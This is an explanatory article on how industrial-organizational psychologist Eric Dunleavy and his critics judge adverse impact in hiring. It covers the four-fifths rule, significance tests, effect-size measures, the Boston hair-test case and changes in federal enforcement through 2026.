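# Eric Dunleavy on the four-fifths rule and statistical tests in algorithmic hiring

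## Adverse impact, its two basic measures and Dunleavy's work

Eric Dunleavy is an industrial-organizational psychologist, a specialist in the psychology of work and hiring. For two decades he has written about when a gap between two groups' selection rates is large enough, and certain enough, that the employer should have to justify it. A selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the employer hires or passes to the next stage. Two groups' rates almost never match exactly, so if employers had to justify every gap, they would have to justify nearly every hiring procedure. Dunleavy argues that an analyst should ask both whether chance could explain the gap and whether the gap is big enough to matter, and that no single threshold answers both questions.

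In US employment law, adverse impact is a substantially lower selection rate for one race, sex or ethnic group than for another, whatever the employer intended. Such a gap calls for a justification. Courts more often use the term "disparate impact". Adverse impact can arise from a written test, a degree requirement, an interview or software that ranks applicants.

### The legal concept

The concept of adverse impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disqualified Black applicants and employees at a higher rate, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company. It reasoned that Congress had aimed Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of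 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, at the consequences of employment practices and not only at the motives behind them.

Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, argues against much of the doctrine but sets out the statutory steps clearly. The person suing must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

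Dunleavy's question concerns the first step, establishing adverse impact. A finding of adverse impact does not establish illegal discrimination, but it obliges the employer to defend the procedure, typically with validation, meaning research showing that the procedure measures or predicts what the job requires. If adverse impact is too easy to establish, harmless procedures have to go through expensive validation studies, while if it is too hard, some arbitrary barriers go unexamined.

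### Section 4(D) of the Uniform Guidelines

Title VII sets no numerical threshold for the disparity. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted one jointly with the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice. This threshold, the "four-fifths rule", appears in section 4(D) of the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*.

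To apply the four-fifths rule, an analyst divides the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group by that of the group with the highest rate. The result is the impact ratio. Federal enforcement agencies will "generally" regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, and will generally not regard a ratio above 0.80 as such evidence.

The word "generally" appears in both halves of that sentence, and most of the rest of section 4(D) consists of exceptions. A ratio above 0.80 may still amount to adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's conduct has disproportionately discouraged applicants from one group. Section 4(D) sets no threshold for either kind of significance. The clause on significance is the part of the federal text closest to Dunleavy's position, though it applies the two tests together only to gaps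 too small to violate the four-fifths rule.

Different exceptions apply to ratios below 0.80. A gap this large may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female candidates atypical. There is no exception for a gap that is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice, presumably because the drafters considered any gap that produces a ratio below 0.80 large enough to matter.

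Another clause allows the agencies to consider further evidence when the numbers point to adverse impact but are "too small to be reliable". They may look at how the procedure performed over a longer period, or at what happened when it was used in the same manner in similar circumstances elsewhere. If an employer has not kept the required data and a group is underrepresented in the job, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records.

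The Uniform Guidelines are the agencies' policy for enforcing Title VII, but they differ from the statute in two provisions that affect how an analyst uses the four-fifths rule. Under Section 4(C), the agencies will not usually examine the separate stages of a selection process if the process as a whole shows no adverse impact, whereas the 1991 statute refers to a "particular employment practice". Under Section 3(B), the employer is expected to look for less harmful alternatives as part of any validity study, while under the statute it is up to the person suing to produce one.

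### The two calculations

Suppose an employer screens 80 men and 40 women. The counts below come from an example in the EEOC's 2023 guidance on hiring algorithms.

| | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80 | 48 | 0.60 |
| Women | 40 | 12 | 0.30 |

The impact ratio is 0.30/0.60 = 0.50, far below 0.80. Women advanced at half the rate of men.

The ratio carries no information about luck. For that, analysts usually turn to the two-sample Z test, also called the two-standard-deviation test. It compares the observed gap with the amount of variation that chance alone would tend to produce in groups of these sizes:

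z = (pA − pB) / sqrt(p(1 − p)(1/nA + 1/nB))

Here pA and pB are the two selection rates, nA and nB are the numbers of applicants, and p is the pooled rate, meaning the selection rate for all applicants combined. Since 60 of 120 applicants advanced, p is 0.50. The denominator is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 × (1/80 + 1/40), or about 0.097. Dividing the gap of 0.30 by 0.097 gives a z of about 3.1. This is well above the usual threshold for statistical significance, about two standard deviations, so the two measures agree.

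The two measures need not agree. If the employer had screened a quarter as many people at the same rates, with 12 of 20 men and 3 of 10 women advancing, the impact ratio would still be 0.50, but z would drop to about 1.5, which is much weaker evidence that the gap is more than luck. The small-numbers exception in section 4(D) addresses this situation.

Analysts often report the test result as a p-value, which is about 0.002 for the original case. This means that if the procedure gave men and women the same chance of advancing, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in about two of every thousand such samples. It does not mean there is a 0.2% probability that chance produced the gap, because that probability also depends on how common neutral procedures are, which the test does not take into account. The p-value also does not measure the size of the gap or identify its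 cause. A high p-value does not prove equal treatment, since a small sample can hide a real difference.

The mistake is common enough to appear in professional guidance. *Statistical Significance Standards for Basic Adverse Impact Analysis* (Morgan, 2010), a paper from the consulting firm where Dunleavy works, interprets a p-value below 0.05 as a 95% probability that the finding did not arise by chance. The paper's arithmetic is correct. In its example, an employer selects 35 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, which gives a z of 2.38 and an impact ratio of 0.57. Morgan also explains that the test should look for gaps in both directions because Title VII protects men as well as women, even though a one-sided test would detect a disadvantage to women more readily.

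The Z test is an approximation and becomes unreliable when the numbers are small. Fisher's exact test counts the possible outcomes instead. If ten men and four women compete for seven places, there are 3,432 ways to choose who advances. In 120 of them, seven men and no women advance. Another 120 are equally lopsided the other way, with all four women advancing. If no women advance, the p-value is therefore 240/3,432, or 0.07, which is above the conventional 0.05 cutoff. The Z test on the same data gives a z of 2.4 and a p-value of about 0.02, so an analyst who relied on it would report a statistically significant disparity that the exact test does not support.

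Morgan reports that the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, the Labor Department office that then policed federal contractors, relied on the Z test in the vast majority of its settlements. It used Fisher's test for samples of fewer than 30 people with fewer than five in each subgroup. With large samples the two tests give nearly the same result, so the choice matters mainly for small employers and jobs with few applicants.

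Statisticians also disagree about when Fisher's test is appropriate. It assumes that the make-up of the applicant pool and the number of people to be selected are both fixed beforehand, as when an employer has exactly seven openings and a closed list of candidates. A hiring test with a passing score doesn't meet the second assumption, because nobody knows in advance how many applicants will pass. Some researchers prefer other statistical tests in such cases, partly because Fisher's test tends to be conservative and can miss real disparities. The mid-p adjustment makes it less strict. Morgan noted these arguments but expected regulators to keep using the unadjusted version, which is likely to produce the fewest false alarms.

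### Dunleavy's career and affiliations

Dunleavy earned a doctorate in industrial-organizational psychology from the University of Houston in 2004, with a concentration in data analysis. He has since worked mainly in consulting. DCI Consulting, a Washington firm that advises employers on equal-opportunity compliance, hired him as a senior consultant to work on pay equity, test validation, and audit and litigation support. He also joined the staff of the Center for Corporate Equality, a nonprofit association of employers.

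Dunleavy co-wrote "On the Legal Front", a column in *The Industrial-Organizational Psychologist*, for seven years. He has also taught graduate courses in statistics, measurement and the law of selection, according to the EEOC's *Eric M. Dunleavy, PhD* (2016), a biography the agency posted for a 2016 public meeting on big data in the workplace. He spoke at that meeting on behalf of the Society for Human Resource Management, an association of personnel managers. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology gave him its first early-career award for practice in 2011 and elected him a fellow in 2015. The Sedona Conference's *Dr. Eric Dunleavy* describes him as one of eleven psychologists on the committee that revised the profession's principles for validating selection procedures.

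The fullest treatment of Dunleavy's field is *Adverse Impact Analysis*, a 2017 volume he edited with Scott Morris, a professor at the Illinois Institute of Technology. According to Routledge's chapter list, Morris alone wrote the chapter on statistical significance. Dunleavy wrote the one on practical significance with Fred Oswald and Amy Shaw, and the opening and closing chapters with Morris. Other chapters present an EEOC perspective and the perspectives of lawyers for plaintiffs and for employers. Kevin Murphy and Rick Jacobs examine why different indices lead to different conclusions. Much of what people present as Dunleavy's view comes from joint work like this or from colleagues' work, such as Morgan's paper.

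As of early 2025, DCI Consulting's *Leadership Team* page listed Dunleavy as vice president of employment and litigation services, leading a group of psychologists and labor economists. The page listed bias audits, which check an automated hiring tool's outcomes by group, among his most recent work.

DCI sells adverse impact analyses and bias audits, mostly to employers, so it has a commercial interest in the question. An employer can easily calculate an impact ratio itself, but it is more likely to pay an expert to judge both whether a difference could be due to chance and how large it is. This is a reason to check Dunleavy's arguments against those of people without the same interest, but it isn't evidence that his arguments are wrong. The statistics above hold regardless of who calculates them.

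### Federal law in December 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the adverse impact doctrine, but Congress has not repealed it. The retreat began in April 2025 with Executive Order 14281, whose stated policy is to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). The EEOC followed on June 4, 2026 with a new National Enforcement Plan, in which the agency states that it will neither start nor continue litigation on disparate-impact claims, according to the law-firm alliance L&E Global. The agency still sues on other grounds. Littler (2026), an employment law firm, counted about 97 substantive EEOC lawsuits in the fiscal year that ended in September.

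Five days after the plan, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional as they stand, because they allow liability for disparate effects without regard to likely intent and so push employers to make decisions based on race. In its view, tests and similar requirements are presumed to be job related, and only practices with no plausible connection to the job can create liability. The office objected mainly to the validation requirements in the Uniform Guidelines and did not discuss the four-fifths rule.

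Still, one of the Office of Legal Counsel's objections bears directly on Dunleavy's question. The office argues that virtually every employment practice has some adverse impact on some group, so the guidelines inject race into nearly all hiring. That is a fair description if any gap counts as adverse impact. The objection is weaker if the rules disregard gaps that are small or that chance could explain. But employers would still have to count applicants by race and sex, and the constitutional objection extends to that as well.

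Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute. Private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII, and state agencies can still enforce the doctrine.

The EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive text of the Uniform Guidelines, which includes section 4(D), in November 2026 with effect from January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). It planned to propose repealing the recordkeeping rules separately. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review. No final rescission had been reported by early December 2026, and the existing text remains in force until one takes effect. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal civilian hiring,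 already removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its own regulations on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

Rescission would remove the federal text that made 0.80 the customary threshold. The statute's first step would remain, and so would the need for a way to decide whether a disparity is real and large enough to count. The National Law Review article treats it as an open question whether courts will still find the guidelines' validation principles persuasive after the EEOC withdraws them. Meanwhile, some states and cities are instead adopting their own bias-audit mandates and disparate-impact standards.

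## Dunleavy's case for judging chance and size together

Dunleavy put the position most directly in an interview about a report that he helped write in 2010. The Center for Corporate Equality, the employers' association whose staff he had joined, wanted to know whether experts shared any best practices for adverse impact analysis. Little guidance existed, and professionals in the same organization often disagreed about how to do one. The center recruited a committee of 70 psychologists, labor economists, personnel managers, lawyers for plaintiffs and for employers, and former federal enforcement officials. (Dunleavy and Scott Morris later counted 69, in their opening chapter of the 2017 Routledge volume.)

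The members filled in a detailed questionnaire on how they would handle common problems of data, statistics and legal interpretation. Forty-five of them then met for two days at Georgetown University to discuss the answers. Cohen, Aamodt and Dunleavy of DCI Consulting wrote up the results in *Technical Advisory Committee Report on Best Practices in Adverse Impact Analyses* (2010).

HR Daily Advisor's *CCE Offers Report on Adverse Impact Analyses* includes the interview with Dunleavy and David Cohen, DCI's president. Asked about the report's biggest surprises, they cited the committee's agreement that analysts should consider both statistical significance and practical significance, which is whether a disparity is large enough to matter. Many people in the field had come to rely mainly on significance tests, which Cohen and Dunleavy described as "heavily influenced by sample size". A majority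 of the committee recommended considering both kinds of measure together, but the members could not agree on which practical measure to prefer, and they stressed the importance of "context".

An employers' association chose the committee's members, and Cohen and Dunleavy gave no vote count, so the majority view doesn't show what most of the field thinks. But the committee included plaintiffs' lawyers and former regulators, who had no obvious reason to favor a standard that might excuse some disparities. The larger weakness is that the members agreed that size matters but not on how to measure it, and the choice of measure often changes the conclusion.

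Dunleavy returned to the subject in 2017, in a chapter on practical significance he wrote with Fred Oswald and Amy Shaw. In the opening chapter of the same book, he and Morris write that many selection tools designed to reflect job-relevant factors also produce different average scores across race, sex and age groups. They conclude that some difference between groups is probably the norm, even without discrimination. If so, two groups rarely have exactly the same chance of selection, which is the hypothesis a significance test examines, and a large enough sample will show the difference.

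### Small samples

The impact ratio is least reliable when few people apply. Suppose an employer selects 10 of 20 applicants from group A and 3 of 10 from group B. The rates are 50% and 30%, so the ratio is 0.60, below four-fifths. But z is only about 1.04, and Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.44, so chance could easily explain the gap. One more selection from group B would raise the ratio to 0.80, which satisfies the rule.

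Joanna Colosimo, who was Dunleavy's colleague at DCI, makes the same point in general terms in *A Primer on Adverse Impact Analysis* (2010). In a small sample, moving one applicant from "rejected" to "selected" can drastically change the result. The reference list in Morgan's paper attributes a version of the primer to Colosimo, Dunleavy and Cohen.

The opposite danger is that a test on so few people will miss a real disparity. If the procedure really gave applicants in group A a 50% chance of selection and those in group B a 30% chance, a two-standard-deviation test on 20 applicants from group A and 10 from group B would detect the gap only about 17% of the time. If the employer selected 10 applicants from group A and just 2 from group B, the ratio of selection rates would be 0.40, but the result would still not be statistically significant.

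More data can settle the matter. If the employer ran the same procedure on four such pools and the rates held, it would select 40 of 80 from group A and 12 of 40 from group B. The ratio would still be 0.60, but z would be about 2.1. For this reason, section 4(D) lets agencies look at a longer period when the numbers are small.

### Large samples

Significance tests have the reverse problem, because they can flag a small difference when there are many applicants. Suppose 50,000 people from each group apply, and the employer selects 20% of group A and 19% of group B. The ratio is 0.95, but z is about 4.0, twice the usual threshold of two standard deviations. If only 500 people from each group apply, z is about 0.4, even though the procedure and each applicant's chances are the same. At these rates, the gap crosses the threshold once each group has around 12,600 applicants.

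The same thing happens with pay. In *Practical versus Statistical Significance*, Aamodt and Hall describe an analysis by their firm, DCI, of 3,000 people in one position. A gap of $36 a year between men's and women's base pay was statistically significant, partly because the sample was large and partly because salaries varied so little. They had also seen gaps of $20,000 that were not statistically significant, in small groups with widely varying pay. They conclude that a measure of practical significance should follow every statistically significant finding.

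Online applications have made very large pools common. According to DCI Consulting's *OFCCP Releases FAQ Guidance on Practical Significance and Validation of Selection Procedures*, a significance test in such a pool only confirms what the analyst already knows, that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. This seems right, but the analyst still needs a measure of the difference's size to judge whether it is harmless.

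### The measures of size

The table gives five common measures for the two examples above and two more, chosen to show how the impact ratio behaves at very low or very high selection rates. The last two columns assume 1,000 applicants in each group.

| | 10 of 20 vs 3 of 10 | 20% vs 19%, 50,000 each | 2% vs 1.5% | 90% vs 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Difference in rates (points) | 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 15 |
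| Odds ratio | 2.33 | 1.07 | 1.34 | 3.00 |
| Phi | 0.19 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.20 |
| Shortfall (people) | 1.3 | 250 | 2.5 | 75 |
| z, for comparison | 1.04 | 4.0 | 0.85 | 8.8 |

The impact ratio is easy to compute and explain, but it depends heavily on the base rate, or how selective the procedure is overall. When an employer selects 2% of one group and 1.5% of the other, the ratio is 0.75 and the procedure fails the four-fifths rule, although the gap affects only about one applicant in 200. When an employer selects 90% and 75%, the ratio is 0.83 and the procedure passes, although the second group's applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. If the aim is to find the procedure where the gap affects more applicants, an analyst who used the four-fifths rule alone would flag the wrong one.

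The difference in rates is one rate minus the other. It works well for the 90% and 75% case, but it doesn't show relative disadvantage when selection is rare. A gap of one percentage point is minor between 20% and 19%, but between 2% and 1% it means one group's chances are half the other's.

The odds ratio compares two groups' odds of selection, which are the number selected divided by the number rejected. With selection rates of 90% and 75%, the odds are 9 to 1 and 3 to 1, so the odds ratio is 3. Because it uses rejections as well as selections, it captures the disparity that the impact ratio understates. An odds ratio of 3 is easy to misread as meaning that one group is three times as likely to be selected. Like the impact ratio and the difference in rates, the odds ratio does not show how many people the disparity affects.

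Phi is the correlation between group membership and selection, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. It equals z divided by the square root of the total number of applicants, which removes the direct effect of sample size. In the large example phi is about 0.013, so knowing an applicant's group would barely help predict the outcome. But phi also depends on the mix of applicants. If the 90% and 75% selection rates applied to 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, phi would drop from 0.20 to 0.14 even though the rates were unchanged.

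Cohen's h, a related measure, is the difference between the two rates after a transformation that makes gaps at different base rates more comparable. Mitratech, a compliance-software company, considers h large when it is above 0.80. The gap between 90% and 75% has an h of 0.40, so it is not large by that standard. The benchmark comes from a textbook on statistics for the behavioral sciences, and it is not obvious that an employer or a court should adopt it.

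The shortfall is the number of additional selections a group would have had at the comparison rate. DCI Consulting's *Minuscule Shortfalls*, by Jana Garman and Kayo Sady, uses the overall selection rate as the comparison rate. In the large example that rate is 19.5%, which would have given group B 9,750 selections instead of the 9,500 it had, a shortfall of 250. Using group A's rate would give a shortfall of 500, so the figure is ambiguous unless the rate is stated.

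The shortfall is the only measure in the table expressed in people, and it makes the disparity in the large example look most serious. A loss of 250 jobs seems substantial even though a ratio of 0.95 sounds negligible. But the shortfall grows in direct proportion to the size of the pool, so a very large employer will almost always have a large one. Some courts have therefore considered the shortfall as a proportion. In *Apsley v. Boeing*, a 2012 age-discrimination case, older workers had received about 99% of the jobs expected for them, and the court found the disparity too small to support the claim, even though it was statistically significant. In the large example, group B received about 97% of its expected selections. On this approach, whether a shortfall of 250 people counts as large depends on how many others the employer hired.

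The "flip-flop" check tests whether changing one decision would reverse the result. It comes from question 21 of the official questions and answers on the Uniform Guidelines, under which agencies should generally not demand validation if selecting one different person would turn adverse impact against a group into a higher selection rate for that group. In the example with 30 applicants, replacing one selection from group A with one from group B gives rates of 45% for A and 40% for B. The ratio rises to 0.89, but group B's rate is still lower, so the result does not flip. The small-numbers exception in section 4(D) would help this employer more than question 21 would.

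Garman and Sady's example shows how easily these checks can be confused. One of 10 women is selected and the overall rate is 20%, a shortfall of one woman. Their other figures imply that four of 15 men were selected. Selecting one more woman and one fewer man would make the rates equal, which is just short of a flip. They present the example as a significant result in a small sample, but z is only about 1.0, which is not statistically significant.

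The one-person check is useless in large pools, since no single decision among 100,000 could matter. According to Mitratech, some courts have used a looser version and asked how many selections would have to change before the gap was no longer statistically significant. In the large example, it would take about 125 swaps. This version instead measures how far the result lies above the significance threshold, so it again depends on sample size.

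None of these measures is adequate alone, so it is understandable that the committee did not choose one, but this lets an analyst pick whichever measure suits the client. Analysts can guard against this by naming the measure and the threshold before looking at the data, or by reporting several measures. A free online tool by Leo Alexander and Fred Oswald makes it easy to report several. It compares the four-fifths rule with several significance tests, reports shortfalls, and lets the user vary the number selected from each group.

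### The four possible results

A gap can be statistically significant, large, both or neither, and the committee recommended weighing significance and size together. The more specific advice below comes mainly from Mitratech and Dunleavy's colleagues, so it should not be read as Dunleavy's own.

If the gap is both statistically significant and large, the employer should find the stage that causes it and be ready to justify that stage. In an example from Colosimo's primer, an employer hires 40 of 80 white applicants and 1 of 20 Asian applicants. The ratio of hiring rates is 0.10, z is about 3.7, and the shortfall is about seven people. Changing one or two decisions would not alter the conclusion. According to Mitratech, an agency or a plaintiff has a much stronger case when the two kinds of measure agree.

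If the gap is significant but small, as with selection rates of 20% and 19% of 50,000, chance is a poor explanation, but the gap alone may not warrant a validation study. The employer should look at the shortfall as well as the ratio, check for other evidence of discrimination, and keep monitoring. The combined approach differs most from a pure significance test in this case, and it also benefits large employers most here.

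If the gap is large but not significant, as with the 30 applicants, the employer should gather more data before drawing a conclusion. When the measures disagree in any way, Mitratech advises looking for anecdotal evidence of discrimination and watching the practice closely. A small employer that fills the job once every few years may never get more data.

If the gap is neither statistically significant nor large, ordinary monitoring is enough, though the true gap may be larger than the observed one. With 500 applicants per group and selection rates of 20% and 19%, the usual 95% margin of error still allows for a true gap of almost six percentage points.

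Judging chance and size together could mean considering both measures or requiring both before calling a disparity adverse impact. A strict requirement would excuse nearly every disparity at a small employer, because few would reach statistical significance. At a very large employer, nearly every disparity would reach it, so the measure of size alone would decide the case. Cohen and Dunleavy spoke of considering the measures together, which lets an analyst treat a large gap in a small sample as a warning. The federal agency that took up the idea moved from the looser reading to something close to the stricter one.

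### The 2019 federal guidance

That agency was the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), which policed federal contractors. On July 23, 2019, the U.S. Department of Labor announced new OFCCP guidance as frequently asked questions, including a set on practical significance. Barbara Ruland reported for the psychologists' professional society, in *Department of Labor Relies on SIOP Members for Adverse Impact Guidance*, that the guidance cited the chapter by Oswald, Dunleavy and Shaw. OFCCP defined practical significance as whether a disparity "reflects meaningful harm to the disfavored group". It also acknowledged that a barely noticeable disparity can be statistically significant just because the data set is large.

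The guidance set no threshold. Scherer and Shoop, in *OFCCP Issues FAQ Guidance on Selection Tools, Practical Significance, and Independent Contractors*, quote OFCCP as saying that no measure was universally accepted and that practical significance could form part of a "holistic evaluation". Rich Tonowski, who worked at the EEOC but was giving a personal view, observed in *On the Legal Front* (2019) that this left open what any given analysis would be based on, and that practical significance might sometimes help the contractor and sometimes the agency. In a companion set of questions, OFCCP confirmed that it would analyze AI-based screening tools for adverse impact like any other selection procedure.

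A year later OFCCP turned the idea into a rule. *Nondiscrimination Obligations of Federal Contractors and Subcontractors* (2020) generally required the agency to show practical significance, along with quantitative and other evidence, before it could send a contractor a notice of preliminary findings of discrimination. The agency said the requirement would help it concentrate on its strongest cases, and that Title VII case law neither compelled nor prohibited the requirement. The rule did not define practical significance, but OFCCP's accompanying guidance gave ranges for the impact ratio. A ratio above 0.9 was "very unlikely" to be practically significant, 0.8 to 0.9 unlikely, 0.7 to 0.8 likely, and below 0.7 "very likely".

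The bands are less abrupt than a single cutoff at 0.80, but they still depend on the base rate, as the ratio does. A gap between 2% and 1.5% counts as likely to be practically significant, while a gap between 90% and 75% counts as unlikely to be. OFCCP said it used various measures depending on the case, including the shortfall and the odds ratio, so an investigator could have corrected for this.

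The requirement lasted less than three years. OFCCP's *Pre-enforcement Notice and Conciliation Procedures* (2023) replaced the 2020 rule and, according to Morgan Lewis' *New OFCCP Rule Changes Investigative Process* (2023), dropped the evidentiary standards and every reference to practical significance. The 2019 questions and answers were separate from the 2020 rule and appear to have outlasted it, because an undated index on the OFCCP website lists a page on practical significance next to one with the same title as the 2023 rule.

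The 2019 guidance lost its legal basis on January 21, 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246, the source of OFCCP's authority over race and sex discrimination by contractors. OFCCP's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) removed the remaining regulations, including the Labor Department's copy of the Uniform Guidelines, effective October 26, 2026. Other agencies' copies are not affected. Employers can still use the guidance as a description of the method, but OFCCP no longer has a race or sex discrimination program in which to apply it.

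## Rival views on which measure should decide

Critics disagree about what is wrong with judging disparities partly by their size. Some lawyers think any test of size excuses too much harm, while some psychologists want a stricter one. Other researchers would combine chance and size in one estimate, or think comparing selection rates is too narrow a check. Dunleavy does not seem to have answered most of these critics directly, so several of the replies below are inferences from his general position.

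### Significance tests should govern

Christine Webber (2023), in *AI Bias Panel Shows EEOC Should Ditch Four-Fifths Rule*, argues for relying on formal statistical tests. Webber wrote for Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represents plaintiffs. The article followed an EEOC hearing at which the law professor Pauline Kim and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan criticized the use of the four-fifths rule to evaluate AI hiring tools. Webber urged the agency to drop the rule. (The EEOC now plans to rescind it, for very different reasons.)

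Webber argues that courts have preferred formal statistical tests since the rule first appeared. As that preference grew stronger, the rule's supporters "repackaged" it as a test of practical significance, to be met in addition to a significance test. Vendors of AI tools also cite the rule to assure employers that their products comply with Title VII. A California bill proposed in 2020 would have recognized disparate impact only where a gap both violated the four-fifths rule and was statistically significant. It would also have protected any tool that satisfied the rule.

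The policy argument is about the people such a threshold leaves out. Suppose 50,000 people from each of two groups apply, and an employer selects 20% of one group and 16% of the other. The ratio is exactly 0.80, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the employer selects 2,000 fewer people from the second group.

Much of this does not count against Dunleavy, who does not treat 0.80 as the test of size either. He could reply (this is an inference) that a shortfall of 2,000 is large by any sensible reading, and that an analyst who weighed several measures would say so. He and Webber's side disagree over gaps that are certain but small, and a court has given the best defense of that side's position on those gaps.

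### Jones v. City of Boston

The Boston Police Department tested its officers' hair for drugs every year. It fired those who tested positive for cocaine unless they accepted rehabilitation and an unpaid suspension. Ten black plaintiffs, most of them fired officers, argued that the test gave false positives for hair types common among black people. The department's experts disputed this claim.

In the drug tests described in the First Circuit's *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), covering 1999 to 2006, 55 of 4,222 tests on black officers and cadets were positive (1.3%), compared with 30 of 10,885 tests on white officers and cadets (just under 0.3%). The gap was 7.14 standard deviations, so chance was not a serious explanation. The relative size of the gap depends on whether one compares passes or failures. The pass rates were 98.7% for black officers and cadets and 99.7% for white ones, an impact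 ratio of 0.99, but the black officers and cadets were almost five times as likely to fail.

The trial judge relied on the four-fifths rule and ruled for the city. The appeals court reversed, holding that plaintiffs who show statistical significance do not also have to show practical significance to get past the first step of a Title VII case. It found practical significance "impossible to define in even a remotely precise manner." It gave the example of a police force that fires 90 of its 500 black officers and none of its 1,200 white ones. The force passes the four-fifths rule because 82% of the black officers keep their jobs. If the analyst compares firing rates instead, firing even one black officer violates the rule. The court added that the size of an effect depends on what happens to people as well as how many it happens to, since losing a job as an alleged drug user is worse than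 losing points on one part of a promotion exam.

The First Circuit conceded that a reasonable reader could find a practical significance requirement in the EEOC's guidelines, though that argument would lose most of its force if the EEOC rescinds them. The court also accepted that tiny gaps are unlikely to reveal hidden intent, and that it is hard to be confident an alternative practice would shrink them. But it thought the later steps of a Title VII case would filter out most trivial claims.

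The later history of the case gives some support to each side. In 2016 the same court held that the hair test was job related, but left a jury to decide whether the department should have added follow-up urine tests, according to NT Lakis' *Hair Testing Ruling by First Circuit Illustrates Challenge of Defending Selection Practice*. If the case had ended at the first step, nobody would have examined that alternative. But the plaintiffs had sued in 2005, so relying on the later steps to protect employers is slow and expensive.

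Webber and the First Circuit both rely on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court described the first step as a showing of a significant statistical disparity "and nothing more". The case seems to support them less than they suggest, because the Court did not have to decide whether a small gap would be enough. The pass rates were 37.5% for black and Hispanic candidates and 64% for white candidates, a ratio of 0.59, and all the parties conceded a disparate impact.

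Dunleavy's approach could have led to the same result in the Boston case. The odds ratio was about 4.8, and an analyst who also considered the severity of the penalty could reasonably have called the disparity large. The ruling does, however, exclude the stricter version, in which plaintiffs must pass a separate test of the disparity's size.

### A minimum effect size

Murphy and Jacobs (2012), in *Using effect size measures to reform the determination of adverse impact*, take nearly the opposite view. They think courts and agencies should disregard a disparity whenever a standard measure of its size is small, "regardless of the results of significance tests". They argue that this would eliminate spurious charges, spare employers and courts from litigating trivial disparities, and let enforcement agencies concentrate on practices that really discriminate.

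They recommend two measures. The first, d, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual scores vary. According to testimony published by the EEOC, the gap on cognitive ability tests has traditionally been 1.0 standard deviation between white and black candidates and 0.7 between white and Hispanic candidates. A d of 1.0 means that the average member of the lower-scoring group scores below about 84% of the other group.

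The second measure, the percentage of variance explained, is the share of variation in outcomes that group membership accounts for. For a yes-or-no decision, it is the square of phi. If an employer selects 20% of one group of 50,000 people and 19% of another group of the same size, group membership explains about 0.02% of the variance. Murphy and Jacobs would call a lawsuit over such a gap a waste of effort, however many standard deviations it amounts to.

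These measures can make a serious harm look trivial, especially when the outcome is rare. In Boston, race explained about 0.4% of the variance in test results. Even if all 85 positive tests had come from black officers, the figure would have been only about 1.5%. With a threshold of, say, 2%, that worst possible result would have been acceptable. The measure does better on the court's hypothetical firing of 90 black officers, where race explains about 13% of the variance but the four-fifths rule is not violated.

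A small d can also produce a large gap once the employer sets a cutoff. Suppose scores follow a bell curve in both groups and d is 0.2, which textbooks usually call small. If half of the higher-scoring group passes the cutoff, 42% of the other group does, a ratio of 0.84. If only the top 2% of the higher-scoring group passes, about 1.2% of the other group does, and the ratio falls to 0.61. Whether d understates the harm depends on whether the scores or the hiring outcomes matter more.

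Dunleavy shares these psychologists' worry about very large samples. But a strict minimum would require analysts to decide by one number regardless of other evidence, and he objects to that when the number is a p-value. This reply is also an inference, and it has a drawback, since an employer can predict the effect of a fixed minimum more easily than the effect of an analyst's judgment.

### One estimate with its uncertainty

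The four-fifths rule and a significance test each give a pass or a fail, and someone then has to reconcile the two results. *Evaluating the adverse impact ratio and its associated uncertainty* (2025) proposes replacing both with a Bayesian impact ratio. The analyst starts with a "prior", an assumption about how likely different values of the ratio are, and updates it with the hiring results. This gives a probability distribution over possible values of the ratio the hiring procedure would produce in the long run.

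Take the employer that selected 10 of 20 applicants from one group and 3 of 10 from another, where the two verdicts conflict. If the analyst begins by treating every selection rate as equally likely for each group, these results imply a probability of about 67% that the true ratio is below 0.80. So the employer learns that a substantial disparity is more likely than not, though far from certain. For the employer that selected 20% and 19% of 50,000, the true ratio almost certainly lies between about 0.93 and 0.97, so the gap is real but modest. (These calculations illustrate the method and are not the paper's own.)

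People often mistake a p-value for this kind of probability. This probability also fits the usual standard of proof in civil cases, the preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. The 2025 paper uses that standard to draw conclusions from small samples.

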